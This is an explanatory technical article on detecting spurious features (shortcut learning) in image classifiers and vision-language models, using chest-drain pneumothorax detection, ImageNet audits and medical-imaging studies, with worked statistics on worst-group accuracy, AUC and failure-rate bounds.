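# Detecting spurious features before deployment in high-stakes perception systems

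## What a spurious feature is and why ordinary testing misses it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "collapsed lung" to a chest X-ray or "pedestrian" to a frame from a car's camera. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from pictures with known labels. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match those labels, but it doesn't specify which properties of the picture the network should use to produce the match.

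A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of an image that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the label is about. The core feature is the property the label is about. A classifier that depends on a spurious feature can do very well in testing and then fail on images where the spurious and core features don't occur together, and in medicine or driving such a failure can kill. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals) as names for this problem, and complain that the communities using these names mostly cite their own work.

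### One thousand chest X-rays

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has got between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has shrunk away. On an X-ray this can show only as a faint edge. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube that lets the air out. The tube appears on the X-ray as a bright line, and it is there because somebody has already diagnosed the collapse. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes software trained to recognise both the collapse and the tube.

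Suppose an archive holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 with a collapsed lung and 500 without. A drain is visible in 98% of the images with a collapsed lung and in 2% of the others, since drains also remove fluid. Suppose also that a classifier responds only to the drain.

| Group | Images | Classifier's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, drain visible | 490 | collapse | 100% |
| Collapse, no drain | 10 | no collapse | 0% |
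| No collapse, drain visible | 10 | collapse | 0% |
| No collapse, no drain | 490 | no collapse | 100% |

Each row is a group of images that share a label and either all have or all lack a given spurious feature. Twenty of the images are conflict images, in which the presence or absence of a drain points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 0%. Average accuracy is 98%, both in the archive and on any held-out set (images reserved for testing) with the same proportions. But the classifier misses every collapse in patients without a drain, who are the ones who still need the diagnosis.

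A rival classifier that relied on the lung itself and got 95% of every group right would be far more useful, but its average accuracy would be lower than the drain detector's. The example is extreme, but real pneumothorax classifiers have relied on drains, as Kina and Petersen (2026) recall in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves, for a simplified network, that training quickly picks up the spurious feature and barely learns the core one, after which test accuracy equals the share of images on which the two features agree. This is consistent with the example, where the correlation and the score are both 98%.

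### Why training settles on the easier predictor

A perfect reading of the lung would match the label in all 1,000 images, and the drain matches it in 980, so a network that relied only on the most predictive feature would use the lung. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain why networks often rely on less predictive features. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the image. The drain is less predictive than the lung but more available, because it is a bright tube and the lung's edge is faint. The researchers generated artificial data in which they could set the two properties independently. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input, multilayer networks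 relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Depth increased this bias, while purely linear models were relatively free of it. The bias also appeared with simple pictures. ResNet-18, a common image network, had to classify them by the colours of a circle and a square, and it favoured the larger circle even when the square's colour was more predictive.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar preference from a budget. They model training as a search for the shortest total description of the training labels:

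total bits = L + N × D

Here L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N the number of training images, and D the average number of extra bits per image it takes to correct what the rule gets wrong or leaves uncertain. The complicated core rule becomes the cheaper one only when

N > (L_core − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_core).

In the archive, knowing whether a drain is present leaves about 0.14 bits of uncertainty per label, and a perfect reading of the lung leaves none. If the lung rule took 10,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), the switch to the lung rule would come at about 71,000 images. A weaker correlation between drain and label would bring the switch sooner. If the two agreed only 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty would be 0.47 bits per label and the switch would come at about 21,000 images.

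More data may not solve the problem, though. The same account predicts that at very large N a network will start to exploit elaborate cues to where an image came from, because even a small gain in prediction then justifies a complicated rule. Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits with artificial colours and watermarks, which are very different from radiology images.

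In the experiments of *Learning from Failure* (2020), networks learned the shortcut first. Training error fell quickly to nearly zero on images where the shortcut gave the right answer, while error on conflict images rose before it fell. The training method matters too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that weight updates from small random batches of images favour core features, while updates from the whole dataset favour shortcuts. But small batches are already standard, and networks trained with them still learn shortcuts, so using them isn't reliable protection.

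### Why a random test split shares the fault

Engineers usually test a model on a random part of the archive set aside before training. Random selection preserves the archive's proportions, and therefore the correlation. If 200 of the 1,000 images are held out, on average two will show undrained collapses, and about 11% of such splits will contain none. When there are two, a model that misses both loses one percentage point of accuracy, which looks like noise. Delzer and Bender add that the validation images engineers use to choose between models often contain the same correlation, so engineers can end up favouring a model that relies on the shortcut.

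Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. They pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the background to the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed water birds on land. A network trained in the standard way, with small batches, reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. On the training images, its worst-group accuracy was 100%. The network had memorized the rare exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so breaking accuracy down by group is informative only on images that were not used in training.

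Images from another hospital make a better test only if the correlation breaks there. Drains are used to treat collapsed lungs everywhere, so a model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs could still score well there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut can hold in both internal and external data, so an external test set alone may not expose the model.

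### In the data, in the network, in the output

Anyone can establish that drains accompany collapses in the archive by counting cases. The network represents the drain if one can tell from its internal activity whether a drain is present. It relies on the drain if its output changes when the drain changes. An audit is meant to detect reliance, but people often mistake representation for it.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed that being able to predict a feature from a model's activity is weak evidence that the model uses that feature. In a common check, researchers freeze a trained disease detector and train a new final layer to predict something else from its activity, in this case the patient's self-reported race. The results were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen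 positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). The new layer reached 0.78 to 0.80 with a detector trained on chest X-rays and 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs. It still reached 0.67 to 0.75 with a network whose weights were random and which had therefore never learned to predict disease, from race or anything else.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found the same disconnect in models that detected fluid around the lungs. The models all encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of life on average when sick and healthy patients in the training data had similar ages, but by 47% when the researchers had tied age to disease.

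A network can also represent the core feature without using it. Kina and Petersen raised a drain-reliant classifier's AUC on conflict images from 0.23 to 0.73 just by recalibrating its output separately for images with and without drains, so the network already contained information about the lung. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, got a comparable result by retraining only the last layer on data without the correlation.

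To establish reliance, someone has to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did so for language models by erasing a property from the internal activity and watching the output. With images one can alter the picture itself and make a counterfactual image, a copy in which one feature has changed and the rest has not. The spurious score, which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) defined in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turns such copies into a number:

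spurious score = P( f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the spurious feature s, f(x) is the class the model assigns to it, and j is the class that s accompanies in training. The score is the share of images not assigned to j that the model reassigns to j when s is added. The drain-only classifier labels every image without a drain healthy and changes every label when a drain is added, so it scores 1. A classifier that uses only the lung scores 0.

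The score counts flips in only one direction, the false alarms that a drain causes. The deadly error in the example is a collapse missed because there is no drain. Measuring that error requires erasing the drains from images of collapsed lungs that have them and counting the diagnoses that disappear. The score also omits shifts that don't reach the decision threshold. A drain that raises the model's estimate of collapse from 10% to 45% flips nothing, but on a slightly more ambiguous lung the same shift would change the diagnosis.

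### When a correlated feature is legitimate context

Correlation alone doesn't show whether a feature is a problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues for language data that individual input features correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, so someone with domain knowledge has to pick out the correlations that threaten robustness. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed used a causal definition. Far more common reasons for objecting to a correlation were that it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53). Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is judged spurious depends more on the intended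 use than on the data.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on how the system will be used. A visible chest drain is decent evidence for software that counts past lung collapses for a hospital's statistics, but not for software that alerts staff to untreated patients, who have no drain. The same feature can also be misleading at one moment and useful at another within a single drive. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous car that should not run a red light because the car in the next lane does, but at a crossing may have only that car's braking as a sign of a hidden pedestrian. Brown and colleagues point out that age can carry real information about medical risk and that removing it may make a model worse, but that a model that relies on it too heavily will fail patients of untypical age.

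*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper criterion, under which a spurious feature is harmful if it triggers the class on its own, as when a model labels a bird feeder with no bird in sight "hummingbird". We can test for this directly, but it covers only half of the drain problem, because the model can also miss a collapsed lung that has no drain. For a safety-critical system, it is more useful to ask whether the correlation will still hold where the system is used, in the cases where a wrong answer does the most damage. For drains, a radiologist can answer that question, which an engineer can't answer from the dataset alone.

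### Errors with other causes

Dangerous errors can also have causes other than spurious features. Visibility may be poor, as when fog, underexposure or a rib in front of a small lung collapse leaves too little of the core feature in the image for anyone to read. A sensor fault, such as dead pixels or a misaligned camera, corrupts the image itself, and repairing the hardware removes the error. A model may also be inaccurate without depending on the chest drain, for example if it is wrong on 10% of images in every group. A model relies on a suspect feature if its output changes when only that feature is altered.

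A gap in accuracy between groups suggests a spurious feature but does not establish one, because one group's cases may be harder to classify. Doctors tend to drain large lung collapses and watch small ones, so a model could do worse on undrained collapses because they are harder to see. Brown and colleagues studied a skin-disease model whose accuracy on acne varied strongly with age. When they varied how much age information the model encoded, the disparity did not change significantly, which suggests that reliance on age was not the cause. The two causes can also combine. When fog hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian is harder to detect, and any context the model also uses has more influence on the output.

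### What a run without failures proves

Suppose an auditor collects n undrained collapses and the model detects every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. If the model detected all ten undrained collapses in a fresh sample the size of the archive, its failure rate on such patients could still be as high as 26% (the approximation gives 30% because it is rough for small n). To lower that limit to 1%, the model would have to detect all of 300 undrained collapses. These make up 1% of the archive, so an auditor drawing X-rays at random would need about 30,000 to find that many. This is a strong reason to search for conflict images deliberately.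 The trials must also be independent, and ten X-rays of one patient provide little more evidence than one.

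## How often models of everyday images rely on spurious features

The largest counts of spurious features come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images in each. Most classes are ordinary things, such as hummingbirds and freight cars, so people without special training can judge whether a feature belongs to the object.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied the neurons in the layer just before a network's output. The image network ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these neurons, and its score for a class is a weighted sum of their activity. For each class, they averaged each neuron's activity over the images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the neuron's weight for that class, and selected the five neurons with the largest products. Five crowd workers looked at the images that activated each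 neuron most, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and voted on whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

Singla and Feizi examined 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 1,160 neurons, because studying every class would have been expensive. The workers judged 160 of the neurons (14%) to be spurious, and 93 of the classes (40%) had at least one such neuron. The 40% can't be generalized to the rest of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi picked the classes on which several models had been most or least accurate.

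They also tested how much models rely on spurious features by adding noise to parts of the images. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions cut ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions cut it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, noise in spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise in core ones.

### Searching all 1,000 classes

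Neuhaus and colleagues searched every class and looked for patterns across neurons instead of single neurons. The neurons with the highest average contribution often respond to similar features. For "hummingbird", the top five missed the bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. Because the feeder appears in only some images, it is a source of variation within the class, and principal component analysis is a standard way to find the directions in which a set of points varies most.

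For an image x and a class k, let φ(x) be the activity of the 2,048 neurons and w_k their weights for that class. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives ψ_k(x), a list of how much each neuron contributes to the class score. The researchers computed this list for every training image of the class, subtracted the class average ψ̄_k, and found the main directions of variation v_1, v_2 and so on. The contribution of component l to the score is

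α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ × ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

The second bracket measures how far the image lies from the class average in direction v_l. The first is the sum of the entries of v_l, which converts that distance into points of class score. If an image lies 4 units from the average in that direction and the entries add up to 1.5, the component adds 6 points. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the network's score for the class. So if one component corresponds to the feeder, its α is the number of points the feeder adds to the "hummingbird" score.

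To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels, within a fixed budget, to make α as large as possible. For one hummingbird component, the result was a feeder with no bird. This method requires an adversarially robust network, one that has learned to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input, because an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. For each class, they made such pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class most confidently.

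For each of the ten components, a researcher then inspected the generated picture, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if the picture showed mainly something other than the class object, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. A second person checked them, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

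Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi's neuron-based method found 630 spurious features in 357 classes when applied to all of ImageNet. They attribute the higher count largely to looser criteria, under which a neuron could count as spurious because it responded outside the object, even if the feature alone could not make a model predict the class.

### Photographs that show only the spurious feature

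Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that had the spurious feature but not the object. They ranked the 9 million photographs of the Open Images collection by α and went through the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that did not show the object but that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class. For the classes illustrated in the paper, this left between 77 photographs (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car). The networks classified photographs of graffiti as freight cars and photographs of eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Many of the photographs kept for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, so the researchers added photographs of feeders from Flickr. The networks labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet also has a "bee" class.

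The researchers kept only photographs that fooled all four networks, so the networks agree partly because of this selection. The photographs prove that many such failures exist, but they don't show how often the failures occur. ImageNet's own test images could hardly have exposed the feeder problem, since feeders appear in the training set only under "hummingbird", where relying on them gives the right answer.

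The researchers used photographs like these to build Spurious ImageNet, a test set with 75 images for each of 100 spurious features. They scored networks by AUC, treating real test images of the class as positives and images showing only the spurious feature as negatives. A network that ignored the features would score 1.

| Pretraining | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
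| None | ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| None | ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-21k | ConvNeXt-L | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| LAION-2B | ConvNeXt-L | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, roughly halved the shortfall from a perfect score. One likely reason is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network has to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. "Flagpole" and "bookshop" were still strongly affected. Pretraining on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, brought no further improvement.

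When the researchers removed the spurious components' contributions to each class score, the robust network's mean AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The components therefore caused some of the network's reliance on spurious features, but nearly two thirds of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1 remained.

### Lower bounds, and why they are not error rates

These counts are lower bounds on the number of spurious features that a complete search would find under the same definition. Singla and Feizi looked at five of 2,048 neurons per class, and they warn that their method may miss cues with no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. Neuhaus and colleagues looked at ten components of one network, and their criterion excludes features that matter only when absent, as the drain can. The searches also missed features that others found. For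 example, Salient ImageNet doesn't include any of the hummingbird, freight car and koala features.

The 233 classes are nearly one in four, but that isn't an error rate. A spurious feature causes a false alarm only when it appears without the object and the model is fooled:

errors from the feature = P(feature without object) × P(model fooled | feature without object)

Suppose a feeder without a hummingbird appears in one of every 10,000 images, and a model labels 60% of those images "hummingbird". The feature then causes errors in 0.006% of all images. In a camera pointed at a feeder, the same model could be wrong in more than half of all frames. The number of classes with spurious features is the same in both cases, but we can't estimate how often a feeder will appear without a hummingbird unless we know where the system will be used.

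The second factor also varies from image to image. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps with software, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. When the object covered a quarter of the picture, ResNet-50 recognised 65.9% of objects on their original backgrounds and 46.6% on random ones. When it covered a sixteenth, the figures were 38.6% and 8.7%. Some of the difference is probably because pasted rectangles look less natural on a foreign background. Still, the background mattered most when the object was small, so a test with large, centred objects will underestimate reliance on it.

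### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of classes to search, and its training data are too vast for anyone to label. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues therefore built their 2025 benchmark, SpuriVerse, from a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

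For each of the 194 cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. In one case an umbrella had led to the answer "rainy" in a sunlit scene, so the pictures showed sunny scenes with and without umbrellas. The final benchmark contains the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it.

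Ten pictures on each side is a small sample for this check. A model that was right 70% of the time regardless of the feature would show a gap that large by chance in about 11% of comparisons. If three such models made independent errors, at least one of them would show it about 30% of the time. Some of the 124 have probably passed by chance, although human reviewers had already found each of them plausible.

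| Model | Real images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested got 35.0% of the real images right, which is worse than guessing. (Their preprint gave 37.9%, which they later revised.) GPT-4o had already got every one of these real images wrong, and other models tend to make similar mistakes, so the low score is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. The generated images are a fairer test, although they were also selected, and the 15 models scored 33 to 52 points lower on them than on ordinary questions.

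The 124 cases make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions. These percentages are also lower bounds on prevalence, because Yang and colleagues started from wrong answers and so excluded any question that GPT-4o answered correctly by using a spurious feature.

Fine-tuning (further training) on the generated images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on real images with unfamiliar spurious features from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that models rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. Another possible explanation is that the suggestive cue in the generated images always pointed to a wrong answer. A model could do well on them by learning to reject the answers such cues suggest, and would then make mistakes on ordinary images, where those answers are usually right.

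Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed the core feature in images and left the misleading one in place. They added a leg to pictures of animals and a stripe to a familiar logo, then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count. The models made no mistakes on the unmodified pictures, but their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered ones and 1% on three-legged birds. The kind of animal is a spurious feature here because it predicts the number of legs, but the question is about the legs in the picture. Models count poorly in general, but poor counting alone wouldn't explain why about 76% of the answers were exactly the familiar number. Some of the bias comes from knowledge the models learned from text. The image also contributes, since blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points.

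### Whether better models rely on spurious features less

Better models usually make fewer mistakes on conflict images, but they still make more on these than on ordinary images. In SpuriVerse, o3 scored 22 points higher than the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 on the generated images, but both scored 35 to 40 points lower on those images than on ordinary questions. GPT-4o-mini did better than LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary questions but worse on questions with a spurious feature.

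*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, on 50 questions about whether a photograph contained a certain object. The researchers then used the same photographs but asked about objects that conflicted with the scene, such as a sheep in a field with a cow. GPT-5's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false alarms and would be about 50 for guessing, fell from 100 to 61. The sample is small, and the new objects may simply have been harder to see. But on a larger set of 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 found 84% of large objects, compared with 94% in a conventional test, so small size doesn't explain all of the drop. GPT-5 scored 78.6 on the larger set, slightly behind Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, at 79.6. This comparison may be unfair to GPT-5, because the researchers had used GPT-5 itself to choose objects that it would not expect in the scene.

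A comparison of two generations of Qwen models gives mixed results. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose objects that often accompany a target, used a detector to rank photographs by whether they contained these objects, and compared a model's answers on photographs from the two ends of the ranking. For each target, they reported the companion object with the largest effect. The revised study covers Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, as well as the older Qwen2-VL.

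| Drop in recognition without the companion object | Qwen2-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 6.7 points | 13.8 points |
| COCO, photographs of everyday scenes | 15.2 points | 10.5 points |

False alarms followed the same pattern. When the companion object was present and the target absent, the newer model reported the target more often than the older one on ImageNet (18.8% against 12.1%) but less often on COCO (6.8% against 13.5%). Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their results to compare models directly. Picking the largest of many effects also exaggerates its size, and photographs without the companion object may be harder for other reasons. Even so, the newer model had substantial gaps on both datasets. None of these studies tested the frontier models of late 2026, so it is not known whether those models have closed the gap.

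A model with higher ordinary accuracy can rely more on the background. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one of which was trained with more heavily altered copies of its images, a standard way to make a network more robust. This version had higher ordinary accuracy (80.3% against 76.1%). When the object was in a corner and covered a quarter of the picture, this version was also more accurate on original backgrounds (68.2% against 64.2%) but less accurate on random ones (36.4% against 46.6%).

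## Spurious features in medical imaging, driving and site safety

A medical imaging model that relies on a spurious feature can miss a disease and send a patient home untreated. Medical images contain clues about the hospital, the imaging method and the patient, and many of these clues predict the diagnosis. *RoentMod* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, lists three well-established sources of shortcuts: differences between hospitals or wards, patient attributes such as age and sex, and devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

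### Hospitals and scanners

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Another network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

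A short calculation gives the value of that knowledge. If a classifier uses only one yes-or-no feature, its AUC is

AUC = (1 + share of positives with the feature − share of negatives with it) / 2

About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone should therefore give an AUC of (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. Knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, and the network trained on both collections scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

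To check whether the pneumonia model relied on the hospital, the researchers also trained it on sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one as at the other. The tenfold difference raised the AUC on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 pneumonia images.

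Differences within one hospital system can have the same effect. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, each with five facts about the patient (such as age and a recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case (such as the model of scanner and the priority of the order). Their models predicted all 19 from the image better than chance, and predicted the model of scanner almost perfectly (AUC 1.00). The researchers then tested the fracture model on sets in which the patients without a fracture increasingly resembled those with one.

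| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient facts | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital facts | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. Matching can also make a test harder because the remaining uninjured patients look more like injured ones. But when Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on another team's hip-fracture model, matching on fewer facts, its score stayed at 0.99, so a model that has learned to detect fractures can evidently pass. Badgeley and colleagues' own model used image features learned from everyday photographs, which may be too coarse to show a fracture line.

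Networks also learn such circumstances when an image contains nothing else to learn. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on a collection of more than 25,000 knee X-rays, a figure given in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63. A knee has no core feature for eating beans, so any AUC above 0.5 must come from features that happen to correlate with diet. One candidate is the clinic, which Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) could predict from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*. The researchers had little success in removing such cues, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. The network could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray, and when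 they blocked one cue it learned another, so an auditor who has removed one shortcut has to search again.

People may also be unable to see the traces a scanner leaves in its images. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced spurious correlations into a dataset of MRI scans from more than 900 patients with breast cancer. Each scan is a stack of about 250 slices, and the task was to identify which slices showed a tumour. Most patients' scans contain slices with and without tumours, so the scanner type is normally a weak predictor of the label. To make it predictive, the researchers built the training and validation sets with tumour slices only from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and tumour-free slices only from 3-tesla scanners. They did the same with other features and tested every model on 150 randomly chosen patients.

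| Planted feature | Validation accuracy (ResNet-50 / ViT-B) | Test accuracy (ResNet-50 / ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% / 76% | 77% / 81% |
| Field strength | 99% / 99% | 52% / 55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% / 100% | 52% / 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% / 81% | 72% / 71% |
| Menopause | 85% / 71% | 71% / 69% |
| Type of surgery | 70% / 75% | 74% / 77% |

Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength and orientation experiments ten times with different patients and found the same collapse in performance. People can't tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye, so a radiologist looking through the training data would not have suspected a problem, but checking the scanner settings stored with each image would have revealed it immediately.

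All five planted features predicted the label perfectly in training, but the networks came to rely completely on only two. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that a feature's availability, as well as its predictivity, affects whether a network uses it. The type of surgery gave no advantage in validation, so the networks probably could not detect it in the slices. Real archives seldom contain perfect correlations, so the fall to 52% is a worst case.

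### Chest drains, from 2020 to 2026

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues made the chest drain a standard example of a spurious feature in 2020. Their network, trained on the NIH X-rays, detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues. In that paper, from August 2026, they looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network, attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths, and trained each to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH images. The deepest classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without.

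That gap is much smaller than the one from 2020, but this doesn't mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains. The study's breakdown of its test images suggests that each score compares collapsed lungs with other lungs of the same drain status. If so, a model that responded only to drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. There could also be a gap for a model that ignored drains, since doctors tend to drain the larger collapses.

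The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled drains in the images of collapsed lungs, and a network trained on those labels labelled the rest. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a drain in three that were marked "no drain". By these labels, 63% of the collapsed lungs in the test set and 46% of the other lungs had a drain, and the second figure seems high. If both figures were right, the drain alone would give an AUC of (1 + 0.63 − 0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.59, so even a model that relied heavily on drains would gain little in this test.

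Earlier work with artificial shortcuts found that small, localised ones, such as a red square, raise a network's confidence in its later layers. In MedCLIP, classifiers at different depths showed similar confidence for the groups with and without collapse and drain until the 13th of 16 blocks, where the groups separated. Pedersen and colleagues consider this a sign of a localised shortcut, but the edge of a collapsed lung is also localised and could produce the same pattern. They measure confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, which doesn't show whether a drain pushed the prediction towards "collapse" or away from it.

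The same study looked for traces of the scanner in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, but the test set contained only four cases of collapsed lung from one of the two scanner makes. PadChest also includes a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

### Cancer markers that occur together

A spurious feature can also be real biology. Developers have trained networks to predict which mutations a tumour carries from microscope images of thin slices of it, so that patients might not need a molecular test. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* is a study of such networks that covers more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. The University of Warwick summarises it in *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (March 2026).

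Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur together with microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair. A network can learn to recognise the instability and report a BRAF mutation. Such a network can't tell which tumours with the instability also have the mutation. The researchers therefore measured accuracy within groups of tumours that share a trait, such as high-grade breast cancers, and found that it fell substantially. Patients whose tumours have one marker without the other are most at risk, because a wrong prediction can lead to the wrong drug.

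They also compared the networks with a simpler predictor, the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assign by eye. For some markers, the networks were right just over 80% of the time and grade about 75%. A hospital that already records grade would therefore gain only about five percentage points of accuracy from the networks on these markers, far less than "80% accurate" suggests. The similar accuracy does not prove that the networks rely on grade, since two predictors can be about equally accurate and err on different patients.

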